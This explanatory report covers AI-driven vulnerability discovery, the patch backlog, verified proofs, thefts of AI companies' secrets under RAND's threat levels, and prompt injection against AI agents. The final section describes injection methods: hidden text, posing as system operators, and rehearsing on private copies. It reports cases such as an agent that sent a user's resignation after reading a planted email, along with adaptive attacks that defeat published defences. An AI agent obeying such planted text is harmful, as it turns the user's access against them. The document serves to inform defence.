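Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic reported about 650 open-source flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. The backlog grew by about 550 a month, from 1,499 to 4,458. To keep it from growing, maintainers would have to patch flaws six and a half times as fast. If Anthropic stopped reporting flaws, maintainers would still need almost four years to clear the backlog at about 100 a month.

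The true backlog is smaller, because some reports are false or duplicates and some repairs were not announced. The main obstacle seems to be a shortage of people who are free to write patches. Companies that used Anthropic's public tools on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, because they could assign paid staff to the work. The time it takes to write a patch is a smaller obstacle. Anthropic put the average for a serious flaw at two weeks, and the backlog comes to fewer than seven flaws a project. If every project completed one patch every two weeks, the backlog would be gone in about three months.

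Money and AI may help with repairs. The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits in August for open-source security, including automated patching. A person must still approve each patch, which is worth keeping as a rule because a hasty repair can create a new flaw. Repairs also displace other work, and Firefox's engineers now spend 27% of their effort on security flaws, up from about 10% a year ago, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). Google repaired a record 429 flaws in Chrome in June.

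A patch protects users only once they install it. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can patch and "push those patches out to users quickly". Slow installation creates a second backlog, made up of flaws that have a public patch users have not yet installed. If a maker patches R flaws a month and users take T months to install each patch, this backlog contains R × T flaws at any moment.

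Mozilla repaired about 25 security flaws a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. If every month were like April and a user installed updates after a week, about 100 flaws that Mozilla had already repaired would remain on that user's machine at any time. With a delay of 43 days, the median that Verizon found for full repair of known exploited flaws, about 600 would remain, up from about 36 at the 2025 pace. Installing the updates is no more work, since one update contains hundreds of repairs. But postponing them is more dangerous, because attackers can learn from each repair where the flaw was.

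Turning a repair into an exploit used to require an expert, which gave some protection to users who were slow to update. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested how much of that protection remains. Firefox's code is public, so a repair can be visible before the update reaches users. GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, turned such repairs into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The victim would only have to click a link. Even users who install every update on the day it appears would have been exposed, so Schneier's condition is not fully met even for a browser that updates itself. Mozilla could narrow this gap by publishing repairs and updates closer together.

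Much other software is worse off, because a firewall or a hospital device may wait months for someone to update it. Starting in January 2027, Anthropic plans to shorten the period before it publishes serious flaws to 30 days, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That would press maintainers to act, but it would also give attackers the details sooner when maintainers don't.

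### Proofs written by AI

A proof can show that a program has no flaws left in the properties it covers, which searching for flaws cannot do. The main obstacle to writing such proofs used to be the labour, which took years for a program like seL4.

AI has greatly reduced that labour. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could turn thousands of specifications into programs with proofs that a computer would accept. The best results were 82% in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in many proof steps automatically, 44% in Verus, which works on Rust code, and 27% in Lean, which leaves more of the steps to the model. On an older set of Dafny problems, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Most of these problems were small and self-contained, and a kernel is much harder because each part depends on the others. But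 the tests used 2025 models, and AI systems have since written long computer-checked proofs of new mathematics.

AI is unusually well suited to writing proofs, because a developer can let a model try a thousand times and keep the one attempt that passes the proof checker.

Proofs that take little labour to write would prevent some of the kinds of failure found in earlier verified systems. With more labour, people could have verified the connecting code in which Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs, and closed the gap between the two proofs for the Wi-Fi standard.

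Gaps of this kind still occur in widely used software. Since 2017 Firefox has contained formally verified encryption routines from a library called HACL*. They are part of a larger library, NSS, which is mostly unverified. One of the flaws on Anthropic's list was in the NSS code that negotiates options when a secure connection begins. That code had room for 22 options, but there were 23, so the last one overwrote neighbouring memory. The flaw was outside the verified encryption routines, so a proof about them could not have revealed it.

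Amazon's engineers checked Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what, in two steps. They proved properties of a simplified model, then compared the working program with that model on large numbers of random inputs. They reported in 2024 that the proofs uncovered four bugs and the comparison 21 more. AI makes both steps less work, but the comparison remains necessary as long as the proof is about the model and not the program.

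Mistakes in the specification remain, and AI may add to them. If a developer asks a model to write both the specification and the proof for the password checker described earlier, the model might specify only that any guess the program accepts must equal the stored password. A program that rejects every guess meets that specification, and the proof is very easy. In *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the best model wrote specifications that were neither too weak nor too strict for only about half of the tasks, although the tasks were small. Newer models are surely better at this, but a proof checker still cannot catch a wrong specification.

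Someone therefore has to read the specification. The specification of seL4 was about a third as long as its code. At the same ratio, a program of ten million lines would need more than three million lines of specification, which would take a person about 15 years to read at 1,000 lines a day. Writing the proof by hand at seL4's pace would take 15,000 person-years, a thousand times as long, so AI could make such a project possible by writing the proof. Even then, confidence in the program would rest on millions of lines that no one person had ever held in mind. AI can also search for unwanted behaviour that a specification allows, but a person who knows what the program is for still has to judge its suggestions.

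Proofs also depend on the hardware behaving as described, and Spectre and row-hammer showed that it may not. And they don't stop a caller from persuading a help desk to reset someone else's login credentials.

### Moving old code to safer languages

Translating old code into a memory-safe language gives a weaker guarantee than a correctness proof, but it is practical for more software. Mozilla was an early user of Rust, but it cannot stop all other work to rewrite decades of C++. AI could make such rewrites practical, and in 2024 DARPA started a programme called TRACTOR to automate translation from C to Rust. A translator can copy a C program almost line by line and mark everything as "unsafe", but the resulting Rust program keeps most of the old dangers. To produce a good translation, it has to work out which part of the program is responsible for each piece of memory, which is often not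 explicit in the C code.

Anthropic's list contains nearly 100 public records of flaws with standard identifiers, and about two thirds concern reading or writing outside the proper memory or using memory after its release. A memory-safe language would prevent most of these. It would not have prevented the flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that let an attacker forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity, or the one in the messaging program Rocket.Chat that let anyone become an administrator. The list also includes Rust programs, such as Firecracker, which Amazon uses to keep customers' programs apart. The Firecracker record describes access outside the proper memory on the host machine.

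Of the 442 flaws Anthropic is credited with finding, VulnCheck knows of two that criminals have exploited. One let attackers insert their own commands into a website's database queries, and the other let them forge a logged-in session. Neither is a memory error. Two cases are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to assume that attackers will give up once memory errors are gone.

### Two predictions

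People who follow these developments make two opposite predictions about attackers. Some expect software to become so much safer that attackers turn to deceiving people, whose weaknesses software patches don't fix. Others expect AI to make exploits so easy to produce that attacking software becomes easier than deceiving people.

The first prediction, which follows from Mozilla's view, is that if the flaws in major products run out, criminals who used to buy exploits will have to deceive people instead, for example by phoning a company's help desk. Language models also make deception cheaper, at about four cents for a tailored email.

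The case for the second is that attackers have the same tools and don't have to wait for maintainers. Schneier argues in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that AI lets people break into systems without the skill this once required, and that freely available models will have no safeguards to stop them. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel flaws and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, each giving an ordinary user greater privileges. In a simulated attack on a company network by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. The Next Web reported that the model could not reliably succeed against well-defended organisations.

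Criminals have exploited only two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, but this is weak evidence against the second prediction. Anthropic reported those flaws privately, often with a patch ready before the details came out, and flaws that criminals find with AI would not be among them. Breach counts are also inconclusive so far. Exploits were already catching up with deception as a cause of breaches before Mythos Preview existed, and neither Verizon's count nor Mandiant's covers 2026 yet.

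Better evidence would come from measures on which the two predictions differ:

| Measure | If attackers turn to people | If software becomes easier |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a working exploit for a fully updated browser | Rises, as flaws become scarce | Falls |
| Exploit breaches a year at firms that patch within days | Fall | Hold steady or rise |
| Users of newly found flaws | Governments and a few specialists | Ordinary criminals too |

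The second measure should be a number of breaches, not a share, and must cover only firms that patch quickly. If exploits increase only at firms that patch slowly, the cause is late installation of patches, and better code alone would not help those firms.

Other changes will make the causes of breaches harder to interpret. A company that gives its staff phishing-resistant logins makes deception harder, so its attackers may turn to software even if software is no easier to break. Attackers can also combine the two routes. An exploit like those in Lee's test requires only one click from a deceived employee, and a phishing-resistant login does not help because the attacker never asks for a password.

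For the next year or two, the second prediction looks more likely for most organisations, because finding flaws has become much faster than repairing them and anyone can download a model that writes exploits. The first may come true sooner for browsers and phones, because their makers can afford to search for flaws and can update almost every device within days. Attackers would then target either old firewalls or people, depending on which the organisation had neglected.

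## 2023 to 2026: how AI companies have lost secrets, and how they guard them

Criminals, competitors and foreign governments want the secrets of the companies that build the most capable AI models. The most valuable secret is a model's weights. Anyone who copies these numbers can run the model without the developer's safety rules. Research ideas, such as a cheaper way to train a model, are also worth stealing. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its employees know the ideas, so protecting ideas depends much more on people.

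### Ten public incidents

In each of these incidents, someone obtained an AI company's secrets, tried to, or allegedly tried to. The table excludes cases where a model being tested broke into another organisation's systems.

| Date | Route in | Loss | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied files to a personal account | Over 2,000 pages on Google's AI computing systems | Misuse of access |
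| Early 2023 | An outsider entered an OpenAI staff forum by an undisclosed method | Details of AI designs that staff had discussed | Unknown |
| March 2023 | Somebody posted Meta's LLaMA model online after Meta had shared it with approved researchers | Model weights | Misuse of access |
| January 2024 | An employee of one of Mistral's customers posted a model | Weights of an older model | Misuse of access |
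| 2024 | Phishing emails to OpenAI staff posed as a user's request for help | None known | Deception |
| March 2026 | A wrong setting left Anthropic's draft documents open to the public | Plans for an unreleased model | Error |
| March 2026 | Anthropic packaged a software release wrongly | Source code of its programming tool, Claude Code | Error |
| April 2026 | Outsiders used a contractor's access to Anthropic's systems | Use of Claude Mythos Preview, but not its weights | Misuse of access |
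| September 2026 | An OpenAI engineer allegedly hid a recording device in a conference room | None established | Alleged misuse of access |
| October 2026 | Hackers posed as well-known figures in AI | Unclear | Deception |

Nine of the ten cases started with a person's action or mistake. The method used in the tenth, the breach of OpenAI's forum, is not public. There is no public evidence that any of the ten began with a software exploit. In five cases, someone misused, or allegedly misused, access that a company had given them. Verizon excludes that kind of deliberate misuse from what it calls the human element. Only two cases involved deception, and at least one of those attempts apparently failed, since OpenAI reported that its filters had kept the 2024 phishing emails out of employees' work inboxes.

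Ding's theft took little technical skill. According to American prosecutors, he copied text from confidential files into the notes program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to his own cloud account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office so that he appeared to be at work. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

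The two leaks of model weights also involved people the developers had trusted with access. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites the Meta and Mistral leaks.

The charge over the recording device is still an allegation. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the device on about 30 September, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The company determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Cameras had recorded the engineer near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. AsiaOne's news report *OpenAI employees warned about operational security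 lapses for years, sources say* (2026) adds that, according to a court filing, he used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was also in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. The device's contents were encrypted, and prosecutors have not said publicly whether anyone obtained a recording.

### Thefts that stay secret

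Whether an incident becomes public depends partly on how it happened. An accidental leak is public from the start, and the trial of a dishonest employee puts the details on record. A foreign agency that copies files through a software flaw leaves much less public evidence, and the company may never notice. Many national security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

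This could distort the list considerably. Suppose spies steal secrets ten times through software flaws and ten times through insiders. If a tenth of the software thefts and half of the insider thefts come to light, the public record will contain one software case and five insider cases.

Companies also have some choice about what to disclose. OpenAI told its staff about the forum intrusion in April 2023, but the public learned of it from The New York Times in July 2024. A company that loses customers' personal data usually has to report it, but a private company often doesn't have to disclose the theft of a research idea.

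A broader definition of an incident would add technical causes. In March 2023, a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, which exposed customers' data rather than the company's secrets. The definition could also include flaws that somebody reports before a thief uses them. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in an OpenAI process that let researchers at Xint move reasoning traces (the text a model produces while working on a problem) between models. This could have made *distillation*, the training of a new model on an existing model's outputs, cheaper for a rival. The table has only ten incidents, so three or four additions like these would change the proportions a lot.

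The list is therefore good evidence that AI companies have lost secrets through insiders and careless mistakes, but poor evidence that they have lost more this way than through software flaws.

### RAND's attack methods and security levels

Because the public record is thin, the most detailed guides to the threat rely on expert judgement. For its report on model weights, RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. It identified 38 *attack vectors*, the individual methods that an attacker might combine to reach the weights, and searched for examples of each in real attacks. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them somewhere.

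In July 2026, RAND published a companion on research ideas, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). It lists 44 vectors in the same nine categories:

| Category | Weights, 2024 | Ideas, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 |
| Obtaining existing credentials | 4 | 3 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 2 |
| Bypassing the access control system | 3 | 2 |
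| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | 5 |
| Unusual access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping | 3 | 9 |
| Physical access | 7 | 9 |
| Supply chain, such as tampering with a supplier's software | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery or planting an employee | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 38 | 44 |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues merged or dropped some digital methods. Most of the new methods involve watching people, listening to them or getting them to talk. One is *elicitation*, which means drawing out a secret through ordinary conversation. Another is the risk from former employees, who still know what they learned at work.

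The number of vectors in a category does not measure its risk. All social engineering, from mass phishing to a call to the help desk, counts as a single vector. The specialists' opinions are a better guide to which threats matter. The 20 who took part in the 2026 study consistently put human intelligence first. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed credentials, wrong settings, former employees and social engineering, mainly because these attacks depend on the defender's mistakes.

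Each specialist judged whether an attack was feasible, and the researchers combined these yes-or-no answers into a five-point score. A high score therefore means the specialists agreed that an attack was possible, not that it would usually succeed. The scores in the 2024 report are also for attacks on an average technology company with basic security, so they probably overstate how easy it would be to attack a well-defended one.

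Both reports match five levels of security to five levels of attacker. The measures in the last column are examples of what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add for ideas:

| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget up to | Added measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 | Intrusion detection |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
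| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million | Formal compartments; monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year | $10 million | Two-person access to the most sensitive ideas; strict travel rules |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | Isolated facilities; government-style clearance; no remote work |

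Insiders are at level 3 because their existing access makes up for any lack of a team or budget. The levels are based on the specialists' estimates of what would be enough rather than test results. Even at level 5, RAND says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

Weights have a definite location, so a company can keep them off laptops. RAND's measures for weights require this from level 2. Research ideas are in code, chat messages, slides and the memories of the people who work with them. Many employees need the ideas to do their jobs, whereas most programs that use weights never need to read the whole file.

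The most valuable ideas may also be among the easiest to pass on. Nearly all large language models use the *transformer*, a design whose central mechanism can be explained briefly. Specialists told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an idea like this could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A complicated training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to steal but not necessarily more valuable.

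Stolen ideas can save a competitor a lot of computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a year of progress cuts the computing power needed by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, so a competitor that stole a year's worth of ideas could match a model with roughly a third of the computing power it would otherwise need.

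A thief can run a stolen model almost immediately, but needs chips, data and engineers to build anything with a stolen idea. The idea may also lose its value within weeks if other researchers discover it independently. But if it keeps its value, the thief can use it in every later model, so a well-equipped rival may prefer a good training method to one model's weights.

### Limits on outgoing data

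The size of a weights file gives it some protection. If a file has S bytes and a connection carries at most r bits a second, sending the file takes

8S / r seconds.

At a limit of one megabit a second, stealing one terabyte of weights would take 8 × 10^12 bits / 10^6 bits per second = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The security team would have that long to notice the theft.

An employee can explain a simple research idea in a minute, using about 150 words. As text, those words take up roughly 900 bytes and would pass through the same connection in seven thousandths of a second. The 2,000 pages that Ding took would take 48 seconds as plain text, at 3,000 characters a page. To make sending the 150 words take 93 days, the company would have to slow the connection to one bit every 19 minutes, and the employee could still explain the idea in person.

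Attackers could also cut the 93 days to about 23 by storing each weight less precisely, which might shrink the file to a quarter of its size with some loss of quality. If they controlled 100 servers, each with its own one-megabit limit, they could send a different part of the file from each and finish in less than a day. The limit applies only to data sent over the network, so it would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

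A company also has to send its customers their answers. If each customer receives text at three kilobits a second, one megabit a second is enough for about 330 customers at a time. A service with a million simultaneous customers needs about three gigabits a second, which is enough to send out a terabyte in about 45 minutes. The company therefore has to limit the outgoing data rate of each machine that holds weights, and stop an attacker from taking over many of them. RAND also recommends interfaces that let programs use the weights but not copy them.

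### Fewer people and second approvals

A company can reduce its reliance on any one employee by giving fewer people access and by requiring two people to approve each use of it. Suppose that each person with access has a 0.1% chance each year of becoming willing to steal, or of giving in to pressure, independently of the others. This number is invented, but it shows how the two measures work together. The table gives the chance each year that there are enough such people to steal the weights:

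| People with access | One can act alone | Two must approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |

Requiring a second approval helps far more when few people have access, because a thief then has fewer potential accomplices. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because a foreign agency that recruits one employee may recruit another, and an honest colleague may approve requests without checking them. If approvers failed to check nine requests in ten, the risk with 50 people having access would still be about 4.4%.

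Two-person approval can protect a document, but not the ideas in it once somebody has read it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make *compartments* their main defence for ideas. Each group of employees sees only the research it needs, so a disloyal or deceived employee can reveal only part of what the company knows. If 1,000 researchers all know everything, the same invented risk of 0.1% gives a 63% chance that somebody puts all the ideas at risk in a year. If the company instead divides the ideas equally among ten groups of 100, each group has a 9.5% chance of containing such a person, and on average only 9.5% of the ideas are at risk.

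Employees' tools also have to stay within these boundaries. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared collection. According to five people familiar with the company's practices, anybody with access could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The collection's size may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work separately under strict controls, and that the shared collection contains neither model weights nor critical details of its models.

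For level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also suggest *canary traps*, pieces of deliberate misinformation. A company gives each group a slightly different false detail, so if one leaks, the company can tell which group it came from. This helps to identify the leaker, but only after the leak.

Vetting is meant to keep out people who are likely to steal. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic says in a filing to the American financial regulator that people using false identities have applied for jobs there and that it expects more to do so. Anthropic also warns in the filing that governments and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join, so a check at hiring is not enough. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026), researchers conclude that AI companies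 need tighter controls on what employees can access.

### How far the companies have got

AI companies publish little about their security, partly because a full description would help attackers. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that two people had to authorise access to its model weights and that it had begun to limit outgoing data. Anthropic did not claim that the standard it adopted then would stop sophisticated insiders, or states that target the company specifically.

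By November 2026, several companies had adopted methods usually associated with intelligence agencies. Constantin, summarising a Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. A former FBI official has run its corporate security since August 2025. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that include monitoring its own staff for risks. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

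Hiring experienced people doesn't show that the defences work. The employees who spoke to AsiaOne said staff had been warning OpenAI's leaders and board about weak security since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". These are the views of a few people, some of them anonymous, and unhappy employees may be more willing than others to talk to journalists.

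OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. One of AsiaOne's sources said that in August 2026 the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. That is a large commitment, but it also suggests that a lot needed fixing. The discovery of the recording device after about two days supports OpenAI's claim that it can detect threats. But if the charge is true, an engineer who had no right to attend meetings in the room was able to plant the device there.

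Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers should slow down enough to manage the risks of AI. According to a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic delayed training its next model from November until January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay, and that six weeks is substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

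The delay was a sacrifice, so it is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than a policy document would be. By delaying, the company also admitted that its security at the time wasn't good enough for its next model. A company can tighten access rules and repair known weaknesses in six weeks, but it probably can't reach RAND's level 5 for protecting ideas, because the special buildings and staff clearances can take years.

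### What secrecy costs

The lower levels of security cause little disruption. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that most AI companies could reach levels 1 and 2 quickly, and think a company could reach level 3 and still be recognisable. At level 4, employees would have to report certain personal relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and submit publications for review. At level 5, they could work on the most sensitive ideas only at approved sites, and some might have to live there.

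Such rules also slow down research, because people often make progress by combining ideas from different projects. The specialists in the study mostly agreed that strong measures were useful and expensive, but disagreed about whether they were worth the cost. Several with a background in computer security doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against electronic leaks were necessary, while most from intelligence agencies considered them essential. The recording device at OpenAI somewhat supports the second group's view, although shielding a room would not stop a device that records inside it for somebody to collect later.

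Secrecy can also make it harder for outsiders to learn about risks. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said it dismissed them for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for their safety concerns. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in. Another had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the researchers' letter. The researchers feared that the dismissals would discourage colleagues from speaking openly about safety.

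OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge who is right. But employees who can't tell which disclosures are safe may stop talking to evaluators altogether. Clear rules about what evaluators may see would reduce this problem, as would a protected way to report concerns, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include in level 2.

Vetting and monitoring affect honest employees too. Suppose a company with 5,000 employees has five spies, and its checks identify 80% of spies but wrongly flag 2% of everyone else. The checks would flag four spies and about 100 innocent people. Without a fair way to clear the innocent, the company would lose good staff, and the others would learn to avoid its security team.

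Foreign employees are likely to bear more of this burden. Having relatives abroad can slow a background check and make travel rules harder to follow, and American security clearances normally require citizenship. A strict citizenship rule would exclude a large part of the workforce. MacroPolo, an American research group, estimated that in 2022 about 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned one in the United States.

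Screening staff by nationality would not have prevented Anthropic's accidental leaks, and it would do little about an American employee who needs money or resents a manager. Companies may still feel pressure to do it, because Ding is a Chinese national and the engineer charged over the recording device is a Saudi national. Limits on what each person can copy, and on who can enter a meeting room, apply to employees of every nationality.

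## 2022 to 2026: AI agents can be deceived as employees can

Companies increasingly use *AI agents*, which are AI models that take actions over many steps, to read email, search files and send messages for their staff. An agent then has some of an employee's access, so an attacker can try to deceive the agent instead. The usual method is *prompt injection*, planting text in what a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison named it in 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

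### Instructions and data in one text

Suppose an office worker asks an email assistant to summarise her unread messages. One is a supplier's newsletter. Its author has added a line in white text on a white background, asking any AI that reads it to end its reply with a recipe for lemon cake.

1. The assistant's software joins the developer's instructions, the worker's request and the emails into one long text.
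2. The model produces its answer a piece at a time, each time predicting what is likely to come next.
3. In the text that the model learned from, a recipe often follows a request for one, so the summary may end with lemon cake.

A recipe is harmless, but if the assistant can also send email, the newsletter's author could ask it for the worker's files instead. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which the user asked a browser agent for an out-of-office reply. After reading a planted email, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. Widely used products have had the same weakness. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything.

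*Parameterised queries* fixed the database version of the problem. A website might build a database command around whatever a visitor types into a "name" box. An attacker can type part of a command there, and the database may run it. With parameterised queries, the website sends the command and the name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command. Such attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, according to David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

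A language model has no such separation. Developers can put markers around the emails and train the model to give the user's instructions priority, but the model learns this only as a tendency, and nothing enforces it.

### Agents and employees as targets

Many successful injections resemble the stories that callers tell help desks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes some that posed as messages from the people who run the system. Others presented the harmful action as a step required before the agent could do what the user wanted. Kevin Mitnick similarly posed as a colleague with computer trouble because people trust an apparent insider and want to help. Developers train models to be helpful too, and attackers have reason to deceive an agent with access to a mailbox or a bank account.

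The comparison between AI agents and employees fails in three respects, two of which favour the attacker. Employees differ from one another, so a phishing email sent to two hundred of them will probably fool a few. Copies of one model are likely to react to the same text in similar ways, so an attack that fails on one copy will probably fail on most, but one that works may work on nearly all of them.

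Attackers can also rehearse on a private copy of an agent, trying thousands of texts and sending the victim only one that works. A caller who practises on a real help desk risks being reported. OpenAI rehearses attacks on its own product, using a model it trained to propose an injection, run it in a simulator, study what the agent did and why, and revise the text. David C recommends watching for failed actions by an agent, since an attacker will probably need several tries, but this won't expose an attacker who has practised elsewhere.

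The third difference helps the defender, because a developer can retrain or redesign an agent and give every user the new version. The trials of phishing training found no comparable way to improve a whole workforce.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

By 2025, researchers had published many defences, often reporting attack success rates near zero. They had mostly tested these defences against fixed sets of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each of twelve defences. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection, and two were meant to stop users from getting harmful answers.

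| Kind of defence | Example | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the user's request after the outside text | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate model that filters suspicious text | PIGuard | 71% |
| | PromptGuard | Over 90% |
| Running the agent again without the user's request, to see whether it takes the same action | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

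Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. So the earlier tests had mainly shown that the defences stopped attacks their designers already knew about.

These rates don't predict how often criminals would succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power, and when they attacked filters, they could see the filter's suspicion rating for each attempt. They also held a contest with more than 500 people. Together, the contestants broke every case in a selected set, while the automatic search broke 69% of them. But a case counted as broken if any contestant succeeded, so this doesn't mean that a typical person beats the automatic search. Filters can still stop crude attacks, as they do with email.

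### Success rates in 2026

AI developers now publish success rates for attacks on their models. The table uses figures from VentureBeat for Claude Opus 4.6, from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), from The Decoder for Claude Opus 5, and from Cross for GPT-6 Sol.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a screen, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
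| | The same, within 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| | The same, within 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | Text planted in outside content | 2.9–3.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Text planted in outside content | 2.9% |

The tests differ too much to rank the companies. They do show that the task matters. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed. They also show that attempts on the same agent are not independent. If every attempt on the screen-operating agent had a separate 17.8% chance, the attacker would pass 78.6% after eight attempts:

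1 − (1 − 0.178)^8 ≈ 79%.

It took 200, so the agent must have been much harder to fool in some situations than in others.

The best result, zero in 129, is encouraging but does not rule out failures. An agent that fell for 2% of such attacks would have about a 7% chance of resisting all 129. The Gray Swan figures are better evidence of progress, because Opus 5's predecessor, Opus 4.8, had a rate of 5.5% on the same test.

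OpenAI's results depend partly on who writes the attacks. OpenAI used an attacking model, GPT-Red, to write injections for GPT-5.6's training. One version of GPT-5.6 then failed on only about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, typed straight into the chat. This is a little like testing employees with the kind of phishing email they have just practised on. Training against an attacker that keeps adapting should work better than training on a fixed list, but it may not prepare the model for a different attacker. Training on more attacks doesn't necessarily help either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that doing so left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may consist of one attack repeated.

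Outsiders can still hijack AI agents. Four research teams did so within ten days in July, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI agent security*; their targets included Claude's Chrome extension. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on models from every leading provider. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in that finding, but its attacks have to succeed in realistic office work. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals had begun to develop tools for prompt injection by August.

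The latest rates of 2% to 4% are close to the click rates of around 2% or less that Verizon found in companies' simulated phishing attacks. This similarity doesn't mean agents are as careful as people, because specialists or models trained for the purpose attacked the agents, while many of the simulated emails to employees were routine.

### Whether anyone can solve it completely

David C thinks it very possible that nothing will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone can trick into using powers they lack themselves. Developers can fix ordinary confused deputies, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, a language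 model may be the wrong tool.

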